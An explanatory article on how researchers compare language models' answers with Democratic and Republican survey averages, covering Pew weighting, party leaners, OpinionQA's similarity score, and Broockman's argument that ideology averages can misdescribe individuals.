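# Comparing the political leanings of language models with the average survey answers of Democrats and Republicans

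## How a language model is placed between two parties

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. To find out whether a model leans left or right in American terms, researchers often give it questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans. They usually compare the model with each party's average, which is either the mean answer of its respondents or the share of them who chose a particular answer. If the model's answers are closer to the Democratic average, the researchers report that it leans towards the Democrats.

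Politicians now argue about such leanings in public. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, are "extremely progressive in their politics" and will build their worldview into every response (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Four days later, Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) called the charge a con. President Trump's executive order that chatbots be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" made Democrats fear a tilt to the right, Schaul reported for The Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

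Schaul also tested the models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 43 percent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made only the left-leaning case, and the other 57 percent set out both sides. These percentages are based on which side's arguments appear in each answer. A comparison with party averages instead measures how far a model's answers are from those of actual partisans, which takes several steps.

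### From respondents to a party average

In the summer of 2022, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked its standing panel whether Democrats are a lot more moral, somewhat more moral, about the same, somewhat more immoral, or a lot more immoral compared to other Americans. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) later put the same question to language models playing the part of individual Americans, so the question is a suitable example here.

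The human answers come from a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2022), in which 6,174 of the 7,176 sampled panelists responded. The raw sample doesn't mirror the country, partly because Pew deliberately included extra Asian, Black and Hispanic adults and extra Republicans under 30 to get more precise estimates for those groups. To correct the imbalance, Pew gives each respondent a weight, which sets how much that person's answers count. It bases the initial weight on the person's chance of being recruited, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches population figures for age, education, race, region, religion and other traits. It also trims the most extreme weights.

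Party affiliation is one of the traits used to weight the sample, so the weighted balance between Democrats and Republicans comes largely from a separate benchmark survey. That balance affects national totals more than it affects either party's average. The other weights matter more within a party. If young Republicans are overrepresented in the sample, for example, omitting those weights pulls the Republican average towards young people's views.

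To get a party's answer, the researcher keeps the respondents who identify with that party and adds up the weights behind each option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who built the OpinionQA dataset out of Pew surveys, write the step as

$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h F(h,q)$$

Here G is the group, F(h,q) marks the option that person h chose on question q, and w_h is that person's weight, with the group's weights adding up to 1. Suppose a party had three members with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two answer "about the same" and the third answers "somewhat more moral", the weighted shares are 80 percent and 20 percent, while an unweighted count would give 67 and 33. The weighted shares are the party's answer distribution on the question.

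The shares have a sampling error, which Pew puts at plus or minus 2.5 percentage points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans in the 2022 wave, including people who lean toward each party. A gap of a point or two between a model and a party on a single question is therefore very weak evidence that they differ.

### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

Party identification is the party a respondent says they belong to. It may not match how they vote or what they think about taxes. Researchers often measure it on a seven-point scale built from a short series of questions. In the version used in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), respondents first say whether they usually think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. Those who name a party then say whether they are a strong or a not very strong member of it. The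 rest say whether they feel closer to one of the two parties. The scale runs from Strong Democrat through "closer to neither" to Strong Republican. An independent who feels closer to one party is called a leaner.

The comparison depends heavily on how it treats leaners, people who lean toward a party but don't identify with it. Kang and colleagues report that in the 2022 wave, 1,886 respondents called themselves Democrats, 1,551 Republicans, 1,885 independents and 777 something else. The last two groups make up about 43 percent of the 6,174 respondents. A researcher who compares a model only with self-described Democrats and Republicans leaves them all out.

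Pew's own tables for the same wave count leaners as members of the party they lean toward, which gives 3,246 Democrats and 2,705 Republicans, together 96 percent of the sample. Subtracting the counts without leaners shows that a little over four in ten members of each enlarged party had not named that party when first asked. "The average Democrat" therefore describes quite different sets of people depending on whether a study includes leaners.

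Many adults still identify with neither party. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* for 2026 reports that 29 percent of adults call themselves Democrats, 28 percent Republicans, and 44 percent independents or something else. The last group consists of the 19 percent of adults who lean Democratic, the 15 percent who lean Republican, and the 10 percent who do not lean or would not answer. A CNN poll from May 2026 put independents higher, at 47 percent, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

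Pew counts leaners as partisans, reasoning that their views and behaviour are much closer to those of the party they lean towards than to those of independents who lean the other way. That is a good reason to group Democratic leaners with Democrats when there are only two groups, but it is weaker evidence that leaners and strong partisans hold the same opinions, since a person can be closer to one party than to the other and still differ from both.

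### Reading the model's answer

The researcher now gives the model the same question, with a letter in front of each option. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues take the probabilities of the option letters, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 100 percent. If "A" had a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.15 and "C" 0.05, with the remaining 0.50 spread over other tokens, the model's answer distribution would be 60, 30 and 10 percent. They leave the option to refuse out of this calculation and compare refusals separately.

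Another method is to have the model write out its answers and count how many choose each option. Kang and colleagues used it to determine the age, income, party and other traits of their simulated people when a life story didn't state them. They drew 40 written answers to each question and used a small program to sort them by option. They chose this method because a model may begin with "Well, my answer is (C)", and a researcher who looks only at the first token will miss the choice.

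The simplest method is to take one answer to each question and treat the model as a single respondent. This loses information, because a model that splits 55 to 45 between two options can give the same answer as one that splits 99 to 1.

How much information is lost by recording a single choice instead of the probabilities depends on the model. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a tuned model is trained further on instructions and human feedback, and its probabilities can bunch up on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early tuned model from OpenAI, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. They describe such models as expressing just the dominant view of certain groups. For a model like that, both methods give nearly the same result, but what that result is then compared with matters a lot.

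Most audits also test a different version of the model from the one the public uses. They query the model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while the public uses a chat product with extra instructions and a memory of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit at Princeton in which 160 users put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This shift is small, under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale if the project's conversion is right, but it means that ChatGPT does not have quite one set of answers to compare with a party's.

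### Four meanings of "what Democrats think"

After collecting both sets of answers, the researcher has to decide what counts as a party's opinion. People use "what Democrats think" to mean at least four things: the mean answer, the most common answer, the distribution of answers to one question, and the combinations of answers that individual members give across questions.

This example uses two invented groups of ten people, whose answers all count equally. Each person answers two questions, one on a tax rise and one on stricter gun laws, by choosing support (scored 1), unsure (2) or oppose (3).

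| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer, each question | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Most common answer, each question | Support | Support |
| Answer distribution, each question | 60% support, 0% unsure, 40% oppose | 60% support, 0% unsure, 40% oppose |
| People who support both | 6 | 2 |
| People who support one and oppose the other | 0 | 8 |
| People who oppose both | 4 | 0 |

For each question, the mean, the most common answer and the distribution of answers are the same in both groups, and a researcher can compute all of them without knowing which answers came from the same person. But group A consists of two blocs that disagree on both questions, while in group B most people side with the majority on one question and against it on the other. Someone who describes the typical member as a supporter of both measures is right about six people in group A and two in group B.

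The mean misleads in its own way. At 1.8 it lies close to "unsure", which nobody chose.

Adding questions makes the gap wider. Ten yes-or-no questions yield ten percentages, but there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and many different populations fit the same percentages. Researchers who use models to imitate survey respondents already worry about this. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests the correlations between questions separately, since a model can match each question's distribution and still get the correlations wrong. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses one component to estimate how often answers occur and another to estimate which answers occur together. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline of artificial respondents whose answers are drawn independently from the correct distribution for each question. Apart from sampling noise,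 this group matches the correct distribution on every question, but each respondent's answers are unrelated to one another.

The same limit applies to the model, because probabilities from questions asked one at a time don't show which answers go together. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) therefore treats predicting recorded answers and constructing a whole population of respondents as separate tasks.

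### Three claims that sound alike

The distance between a model and a party can be calculated correctly and still not support the claim a paper makes from it, which is a problem of measurement validity. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models with parties in Switzerland, first on a voting-advice questionnaire and then on national referendum questions, and the political bias it measured depended on which set of questions it used. A questionnaire score is evidence of how a model answers the questionnaire, but it isn't enough to show how the model leans on concrete proposals.

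Three claims about a model and the American parties are easy to confuse: that it is closer to Democrats than to Republicans, that it is more liberal than Democrats, and that it has opinions like a Democrat's.

Saying that a model is "closer to Democrats than to Republicans" means that its distance from Democrats is the smaller of the two. For example, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Röttger and others, which found that tuned models aligned more with Democrats when writing texts on debated issues. A model can be closer to Democrats without being near either party. If answers to a question range from 1 (most liberal) to 5 (most conservative), and the average is 3.0 for Democrats and 3.2 for Republicans, a model that answers 1 is closer to the Democrats but still two points away from them.

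A model is "more liberal than Democrats" if it lies beyond the Democratic average on the side away from the Republicans. To show this over many questions, researchers usually need an ideology score, a single left-right number computed from all the answers. Suppose the Democratic average is 2 and the Republican average is 4. Models at 1.2 and 2.8 are both closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but only the one at 1.2 is more liberal than the Democratic average. On a single scale like this, any model to the left of the Democratic average must be closer to Democrats, but the reverse isn't true. So a critic can't show that a model is "extremely" progressive, the word Vance used of the people who make these models, just by showing that it is closer to Democrats. Even a score to the left of the Democratic average doesn't show how many Democrats are further left than the model.

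The claim that a model "has opinions like a Democrat's" is about individuals, so party averages cannot settle it. In the invented example, a model that supports both measures is equally far from the averages of groups A and B, but six of the ten people in group A share both its opinions, compared with only two in group B.

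## The case for comparing models with party averages

Most people who argue about chatbots' politics are arguing about which party a model's answers are closer to, and there are good reasons to settle that with party averages. The averages can't show that a model has opinions like a Democrat's, which is a harder question.

One reason to compare models with party averages is that party is the main division in American politics. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sorted American politicians into Democrats and Republicans only, because those two parties receive the vast majority of votes. Nearly all of Pew's 2022 respondents also identified with or leaned toward one of the two parties. Comparing a model with Southerners or high earners, as some researchers do, wouldn't show a voter whether the model favours the other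 party.

Other people can also check a comparison with survey answers. Many studies of political lean use a second language model to grade the first one's answers, and the grader may also lean politically. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, relied on such a grader for much of their work, then repeated the test against the survey answers of Democrats and Republicans, a comparison that needs no grader. They could do this because Santurkar and colleagues had published their code and data three years earlier.

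Sampling error is small for groups as large as parties. The polls that Santurkar and colleagues used had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. If 30 percent of the smallest poll were Democrats, the margin of error on a single answer would be about 3.6 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. For a group that made up 1 percent of the same poll, it would be about 20 points. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) notes that the Cooperative Election Study, a big academic survey of political opinion, is also large enough. A large sample doesn't fix other errors, such as those that arise when respondents shade their answers to look good.

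Finally, a result such as "closer to Democrats than to Republicans" is easy to state and needs no explanation. Splitting people by party can also make other findings easier to believe. Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business asked people to rate the political slant of models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of them, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. If only Republicans had seen a lean, their own politics could have explained it.

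### How OpinionQA measures similarity

OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built, is the fullest version of the method. Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions come from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. They cover subjects from guns and abortion to driverless cars and whether people trust their spouse with money. The researchers changed little apart from dropping questions whose wording depended on an earlier answer and rewriting some others so that each made sense alone.

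The OpinionQA study compared the models with 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion, income, party and ideology. Each group's answer distribution is weighted as described earlier. The party groups come from a single question with four choices: Republican, Democrat, independent or something else. People who call themselves independents but lean toward a party therefore count as independents, and "Democrats" are only the people who chose "Democrat."

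The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Four were base models and five were tuned.

Santurkar and colleagues needed a measure that accounts for the order of the options when comparing a model's answer distribution with a group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is close to the group, while one that always answers "not at all" is as far from it as possible. Many standard measures would treat the two models as equally far from the group because neither ever picks the group's answer.

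The Wasserstein distance avoids this by counting steps. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving the whole distribution by one option costs 1. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so dividing by N − 1 puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the result from 1 turns distance into similarity, and the final score is the average over all questions:

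$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1}\right)$$

Here D₁ and D₂ are the two answer distributions, Q is the set of questions and |Q| is how many there are. A score of 1 means the distributions match on every question.

Here is one question with invented numbers:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
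| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

To turn the Democrats' answers into the model's, we have to move 20 percentage points out of "a great deal". Ten points move one step, five move two and five move three, for a total distance of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.35 steps. With four options, the largest possible distance is three steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.35/3, or about 0.88. For Republicans, the distance is 0.80 steps and the similarity is about 0.73, so the model is closer to Democrats on this question.

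The calculation excludes refusals because "refused" can't be ranked with the other answers. Santurkar and colleagues place a final option such as "neither good nor bad" at the midpoint of the others. If "very good" is 1 and "very bad" is 2, "neither good nor bad" is 1.5.

OpinionQA compares distributions of answers rather than means, although people often call this a comparison with "the average Democrat". If a party splits evenly between "a great deal" and "not at all", and a model splits evenly between the two middle options, their means are identical, but OpinionQA puts them a full step apart and gives a similarity of 0.67. The method therefore preserves disagreement within a question, so objections to comparing means don't apply.

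OpinionQA does lose the combinations of answers that individual respondents gave. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) keeps them by representing each respondent as a set of up to 100 answers. OpinionQA's method would turn the same data into 100 separate distributions, one per question.

### What the 2023 scores showed

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models that are now long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. None of the models represented the American public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

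The scores for individual groups showed a difference between base and tuned models. These are the figures for two of OpenAI's base models, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, its newest tuned model in the study:

| Similarity to | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
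| Republican | 0.805 | 0.769 | 0.679 |
| Democrat | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.718 |

All four base models were ideologically closest to moderates. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and furthest from the very conservative, though its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

Across all nine models, scores with Democrats and Republicans fall in a narrow range, between 0.679 and 0.805. The most Democratic-leaning model, text-davinci-003, scores 0.039 higher with Democrats than with Republicans. On a yes-or-no question, that gap would mean the model's percentage of yes answers is about four points closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'.

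This is partly because of how the score works. In the invented example above, the two parties disagree a lot, yet their similarity to each other is 0.62. The choice of questions also matters. Pew didn't write these polls to separate the parties, and many questions, like the one about organic vegetables, have little to do with party. Averaging them with questions about guns shrinks the gap. So a model with a small gap in its average score may still lean strongly on the issues people fight about.

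A model's similarity score with one party can also mislead if one reads it without the score for the other party. Ada, a small base model, scored 0.804 with Democrats, while text-davinci-003, a tuned model that leaned towards them, scored only 0.718. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, which lowers its similarity with any group whose members disagree. One has to subtract one party's score from the other's to see which way a model leans.

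In this dataset, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence of any lean, because gaps that small can reverse when the answer options are shuffled. Santurkar and colleagues reran the test with shuffled options and concluded that the overall trends held. Text-davinci-003 did stay closer to Democrats, with its gap going from 0.039 to 0.047, but smaller gaps reversed. Davinci went from 0.012 closer to Democrats to 0.003 closer to Republicans, and AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, went from 0.019 closer to Democrats to 0.011 closer to Republicans.

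Almost all of text-davinci-003's answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, while real Democrats were divided. To check whether the model was reproducing the most common answer of certain groups, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until almost all of it lay on its most common answer, then compared the model with these exaggerated groups on contentious topics. The model's answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the majority answer in each party would have made the model appear to represent Democrats very well. Comparing whole distributions showed that its answers were less divided than those of Democrats, which is a strong argument for using OpinionQA's method for party comparisons.

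Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched a group perfectly would match its prejudices too, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on a question where they disagree. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would also appear in ordinary conversation. The Swiss comparison in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gives some reason to doubt that it would, because models that leaned left on the questionnaire agreed most with two centrist parties on the referendum proposals.

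### Using the same scale on a newer model

The main benefit of a fixed measure is that other researchers can reuse it. Graham and colleagues applied OpinionQA's measure to GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, using 1,506 questions from the 15 polls. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a gap of 0.047, which is similar to the gap for text-davinci-003.

One study tested whether a little extra training on one narrow subject would change a model's politics in general. It trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, another on left-leaning answers to the same questions, and others on answers about musical taste. One of the music sets was written in the voice of a working-class conservative who prefers country music.

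| Model | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before extra training | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Left-coded music | 0.696 | 0.620 | +0.076 |
| Right-coded music | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.058 |

The gap moves in the expected direction each time, and an independent test graded by a model showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the party comparison can detect a political shift.

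The separate columns for each party show changes that the gap alone hides. The two left-trained models are both slightly further from Democrats than the original is, but they moved even further from Republicans, so their gaps grew and would make them look more Democratic. The right-leaning economics model lost its Democratic lean by becoming more like Republicans, while staying as close to Democrats as before.

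The figures by topic also confirm that averaging weakens the result. After the left-leaning economics training, the gap was 0.21 on one of the two gun polls and zero on the poll about trust in science.

Tests that don't use party averages mostly show a left lean too, including the Stanford ratings and The Washington Post's 2026 test of newer chatbots. Those two also had similar results for Google. Its models had the least perceived slant at Stanford, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of cases in the Post's test, as The Decoder reported. The results differed for the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models the Stanford raters placed near neutral and the Post found among the most left-leaning. The tests covered different models and questions, so using any of them to rank companies would be unwise.

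### Scoring by the difference between two shares

Researchers can also use party data much more simply, by subtracting one percentage from another. Two recent studies do this, but with different percentages.

*IssueBench* (2025) is a large set of prompts that ask models to write about political issues. For 20 of its 212 issues, the researchers found yes-or-no votes by Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers give their views. They scored each party as the share in favour minus the share against, on a scale from −1 to 1, and scored the models' texts the same way. On average, models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, and closer to Democrats on all but three issues.

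That is a far more visible difference than any in OpinionQA, but the two can't be compared directly. The scale here is 2 wide, while OpinionQA's is 1, and the researchers describe the 20 issues as ones that polarise the parties. They admit that these issues may not represent American politics as a whole. They also can't say why the models lean as they do. A model may support same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without any reference to what Democrats think. Another weakness is that iSideWith's users chose to take part. There are millions of them, so the sampling error is tiny, but a large sample of volunteers isn't necessarily typical of their party.

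Damião and colleagues used party shares to classify topics. Before the 2024 presidential election, they put neutral questions to search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. In a two-party system, answers to such questions would probably mention both parties and reveal little, so they also asked which issues mattered most. They then checked whether the answers named issues that Republicans care about or issues that Democrats care about.

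For each of 15 issues, they took the share of Republican voters who called it important and subtracted the share of Democratic voters who did:

$$L_t = R_t - D_t$$

A positive score means that the issue matters more to Republicans. When an issue appeared in both the Pew survey and the one from the polling company YouGov, the researchers averaged its two scores. For example, if 80 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats choose an issue in the first survey, and 20 percent and 4 percent do in the second, the scores are 0.40 and 0.16, and the average is 0.28. The researchers then sorted the issues into five classes, from much more important to Republicans to much more important to Democrats, and counted how often each class came up.

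The averaging step is a little awkward because Pew let respondents choose several issues, while YouGov made them pick one. YouGov's shares are therefore bound to be smaller, as are the differences between them. An issue that appears in only one survey gets a score on that survey's scale alone.

The result depends heavily on how issues are classified. Of the classified topics in Google's search results, 83 percent matter more to Republicans. Without the economy, which is important to voters of both parties, the figure fell to 62 percent. ChatGPT was more balanced. It mentioned the most Republican class of issues almost twice as often as the most Democratic class, but overall it mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public. Copilot leaned slightly toward Democratic issues, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

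The audit counted which subjects came up and ignored what the answers said about them, so its result can be consistent with the studies that find a left lean in chatbots. A chatbot that named immigration as a top issue and then argued for admitting more immigrants would count as favouring a Republican topic. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure tone and that they had few chatbot answers, only 77 for the American election.

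## The case that a party average can describe nobody in the party

Claims that a model is to the left of Democrats, and not just closer to them than to Republicans, usually rely on ideology scores. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) argued that these scores badly misdescribe people who hold a mix of liberal and conservative opinions, as he thinks most people do.

Broockman, a political scientist then at Stanford, made this argument about voters and legislators, and Ahler and Broockman (2018) developed it further in *The Delegate Paradox*. Neither paper is about language models, and some of the argument fits models less well than it fits politicians.

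### Five Democrats and five questions

Broockman imagines a member of Congress who has five constituents and polls them on five issues. On every issue, three of the five take the liberal side, so the member casts five liberal votes. But each constituent is liberal on three issues and conservative on two. On a scale from 0 (always conservative) to 1 (always liberal), every constituent scores 0.6 and the member scores 1. These scores make the member look far to the left of the whole district. To match the constituents' score, the member would have to vote against the majority on two issues, and it wouldn't matter which two.

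The same thing can happen with a party and a model. Suppose that a party has five members, and that a model gives the majority's answer to every question (L is liberal, C is conservative):

| | Dem. 1 | Dem. 2 | Dem. 3 | Dem. 4 | Dem. 5 | Democrats giving the liberal answer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | L | C | C | L | L | 60% | L |
| Question 2 | L | L | C | C | L | 60% | L |
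| Question 3 | L | L | L | C | C | 60% | L |
| Question 4 | C | L | L | L | C | 60% | L |
| Question 5 | C | C | L | L | L | 60% | L |
| Liberal answers | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | | 100% |

The model gives the liberal answer to all five questions, which puts it to the left of every Democrat in the table. Its answers match the Democratic majority on every question, but they match each individual Democrat's on only three.

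Suppose the developers want the model to match the average Democrat, so they retrain it to give Democrat 1's answers. Its score drops to 60 percent, the party's average, but it becomes a worse match for the party as a whole. It now disagrees with most Democrats on questions 4 and 5. It agrees with Democrat 1 on everything but with the other four on only 40 percent of questions, so its average agreement with the five members falls from 60 to 52 percent.

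Answer distributions like OpinionQA's can't recover the individual members either. If a researcher simulated Democrats by drawing each answer separately from the 60–40 split, about 8 percent would be liberal on all five questions and 1 percent conservative on all five, but the party in the table has no members of either kind.

This example proves only that an average can describe nobody, and real parties aren't this neat. If Democrats formed two opposing blocs, like group A in the earlier example, the all-liberal model would have the same opinions as most of them. Whether the average describes any actual Democrats depends on how mixed their opinions are.

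### Why a consistent score can look extreme

Broockman argues that ideology scores mainly measure consistency, or how often someone's answers fall on the same political side. Researchers tend to read these scores as measures of extremity, or how far someone's position on a particular question is from the centre.

He illustrates the difference with a voter and a legislator. The voter thinks public schools should not let gay people teach, and also wants open borders with unlimited immigration. The legislator supports civil unions but not same-sex marriage, and wants to limit low-skilled immigration and protect the border. Both then answer yes or no to whether gay marriage should be illegal and whether immigration should be restricted. The voter answers yes to the first and no to the second, and these conservative and liberal answers average to a moderate score. The legislator answers yes to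 both and gets the most conservative score possible. The scale therefore rates the legislator as more extreme than the voter, even though the legislator's opinions are fairly mild and the voter's are extreme.

Yes-or-no questions can't reveal this because they record only which side someone is on. Broockman therefore ran two national surveys with more detailed questions. They covered twelve issues, including health care, guns, immigration, taxes and abortion, and each question offered seven concrete policies running from left to right. His research assistants catalogued the positions of all the senators in the Congress of the time, so that the typical Democratic position would always be option 3 and the typical Republican position option 5. He later put the same questions to a group of state legislators. These are the shares choosing each option on the typical issue:

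| Option | What it represents | Public | State legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most liberal policy on offer | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | Also further left than nearly all Democrats in Congress | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | Typical Democratic position | 19% | 26% |
| 4 | Between the parties, usually the status quo | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | Typical Republican position | 19% | 22% |
| 6 | Further right than most Republican politicians | 9% | 9% |
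| 7 | Most conservative policy on offer | 9% | 5% |

More than a quarter of the public chose one of the two most left-wing options on the typical issue (Broockman rounds this up to about 30 percent). Counting both ends of the scale, 45 percent chose an option more extreme than either party's position. But when Broockman averaged each person's twelve answers, nearly everyone's average was close to 4, and almost nobody's was as far left as 1 or 2.

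On taxes, 43 percent of respondents chose option 1 or 2, while on immigration 29 percent chose option 7, the most conservative policy. Someone who did both would average near the middle, and so would someone who chose option 4 every time, although the two would agree on almost nothing.

On the typical issue, the legislators' answers were a little less extreme than the public's, with 36 percent beyond the parties' positions. But their individual averages were much further apart, because each legislator tended to take the same side on every issue. This is evidence that consistency alone can push people's scores apart, but only weak evidence about legislators in general, because the sample wasn't representative.

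Broockman also checked whether people with extreme scores hold extreme opinions. He calculated each respondent's score from about twenty yes-or-no questions using item response theory, a statistical method that gives more weight to questions that separate liberals from conservatives well. He counted how often each person chose an extreme option (1, 2, 6 or 7) on the twelve detailed questions. People with very liberal or very conservative scores chose extreme options no more often than people in the middle.

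That result is a weaker defense of a left-leaning model than it may seem. People with very liberal scores did choose more of the far-left options, and the total didn't rise because they chose fewer of the far-right ones. If models resemble people in this respect, a very liberal score is some evidence of far-left opinions, though it's still necessary to look at the opinions themselves.

One research team judged what counted as option 1 or option 7, and Broockman accepts that other issues could give different results. The figures also describe the whole American public. Democrats alone are probably less mixed than a sample that includes Republicans and independents, so the surveys can't show how badly an average describes Democrats.

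### Are mixed answers just noise?

Defenders of ideology scores reasonably reply that people answer surveys carelessly, misread questions and sometimes guess. Suppose every Democrat were liberal on five issues but gave the wrong answer one time in five. Each question would get 80 percent liberal answers, but only about a third of Democrats would give liberal answers to all five. Most Democrats would appear to have mixed opinions, even though none did. An all-liberal model would then have the typical Democrat's true opinions, and averaging many answers from each person would help to uncover those opinions.

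Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder made the best-known case that averaging removes this noise in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They argued that people's opinions look much more stable when researchers combine several questions on the same broad subject. Broockman counts them among a growing number of scholars who think that one or two underlying dimensions explain nearly all of people's political opinions, and that survey error hides this pattern. Ahler and Broockman compare this view to the way testers treat a maths exam, where the total score is a much better guide to a student's ability than any one wrong answer.

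Survey answers contain noise. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, which tested questions of this kind, estimated that, on average, random error accounts for 23 percent of the variation in answers and valid differences between people account for 76 percent. It is harder to tell whether noise can explain why one person's answers on different issues fit together so poorly.

Broockman tested this by asking people the same questions again about two months later, and 515 of them answered both times. If a single ideology plus random error produced all the answers, someone's first answer on guns would predict their second answer on guns no better than their second answer on taxes, because both would reflect that ideology with equal error. If people have real opinions about guns in particular, they should mostly give the same answer on guns both times.

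Respondents mostly repeated their answers. The average correlation between answers in the two surveys was 0.56 for the same issue and only 0.13 for different issues, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. So a Democrat who gives a conservative answer on guns probably didn't do so by mistake.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how strongly opinions on different issues would be related if there were no noise. The standard correction divides the correlation between two questions by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, meaning how well each question predicts itself. Using the average of 0.56 for both questions gives

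$$\frac{0.13}{\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.56}} \approx 0.23$$

If one ideology explained everything, the result would be close to 1. The estimate assumes that people's mistakes are independent each time they answer. Someone who misreads a question the same way twice will look more reliable than they are, which would make 0.23 too low. But for the corrected figure to reach 1, the questions' true reliability would have to be as low as 0.13, which is hard to believe.

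I think the strong version of the noise reply therefore fails for the public as a whole.

An average doesn't show whether most Americans hold strong opinions that cancel out or hold moderate ones. Anthony Fowler told the Niskanen Center that most people fall somewhere in the middle of a single left-right line.

### The delegate paradox

Ahler and Broockman took the five-voter example to real members of Congress. Their "delegate paradox" is that a politician who represents constituents as closely as possible on each issue can look far more extreme than the constituents do. It arises because there are two ways to measure how well a politician L matches a set of constituents C on a set of issues I:

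$$\text{Ideological distance} = \left| f(L) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} f(c) \right|$$

$$\text{Issue agreement} = \frac{1}{|I||C|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}(L_i = c_i)$$

In the first formula, f is a person's ideology score, which in the simplest case is the share of issues on which they take the liberal side. The second formula gives the share of all constituent-issue pairs in which the politician and the constituent agree.

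On a yes-or-no issue, a politician agrees with the share of constituents who take the same side. A politician therefore maximizes agreement by siding with the majority on every issue, even when the majority is only 51 percent. If a narrow majority takes the liberal side on every issue, the delegate who agrees with constituents most is liberal on every issue, and the ideological distance between the delegate and the constituents grows.

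Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman from California, is their main example. They took the five survey respondents in the middle of Schiff's district on the ideology score and compared their answers with Schiff's votes on five bills from 2009, including the economic stimulus and Obamacare. The five respondents gave the liberal answer 72 percent of the time on average, while Schiff voted for all five bills. A hypothetical moderate who opposed only the stimulus would be much closer to them in ideology, at a distance of 0.08 instead of 0.28. But most of the five supported the stimulus. Schiff agrees with them in 72 percent of the pairings and the moderate in 68 percent. (The paper prints 64 percent for the moderate, but the answers in its own table give 68.)

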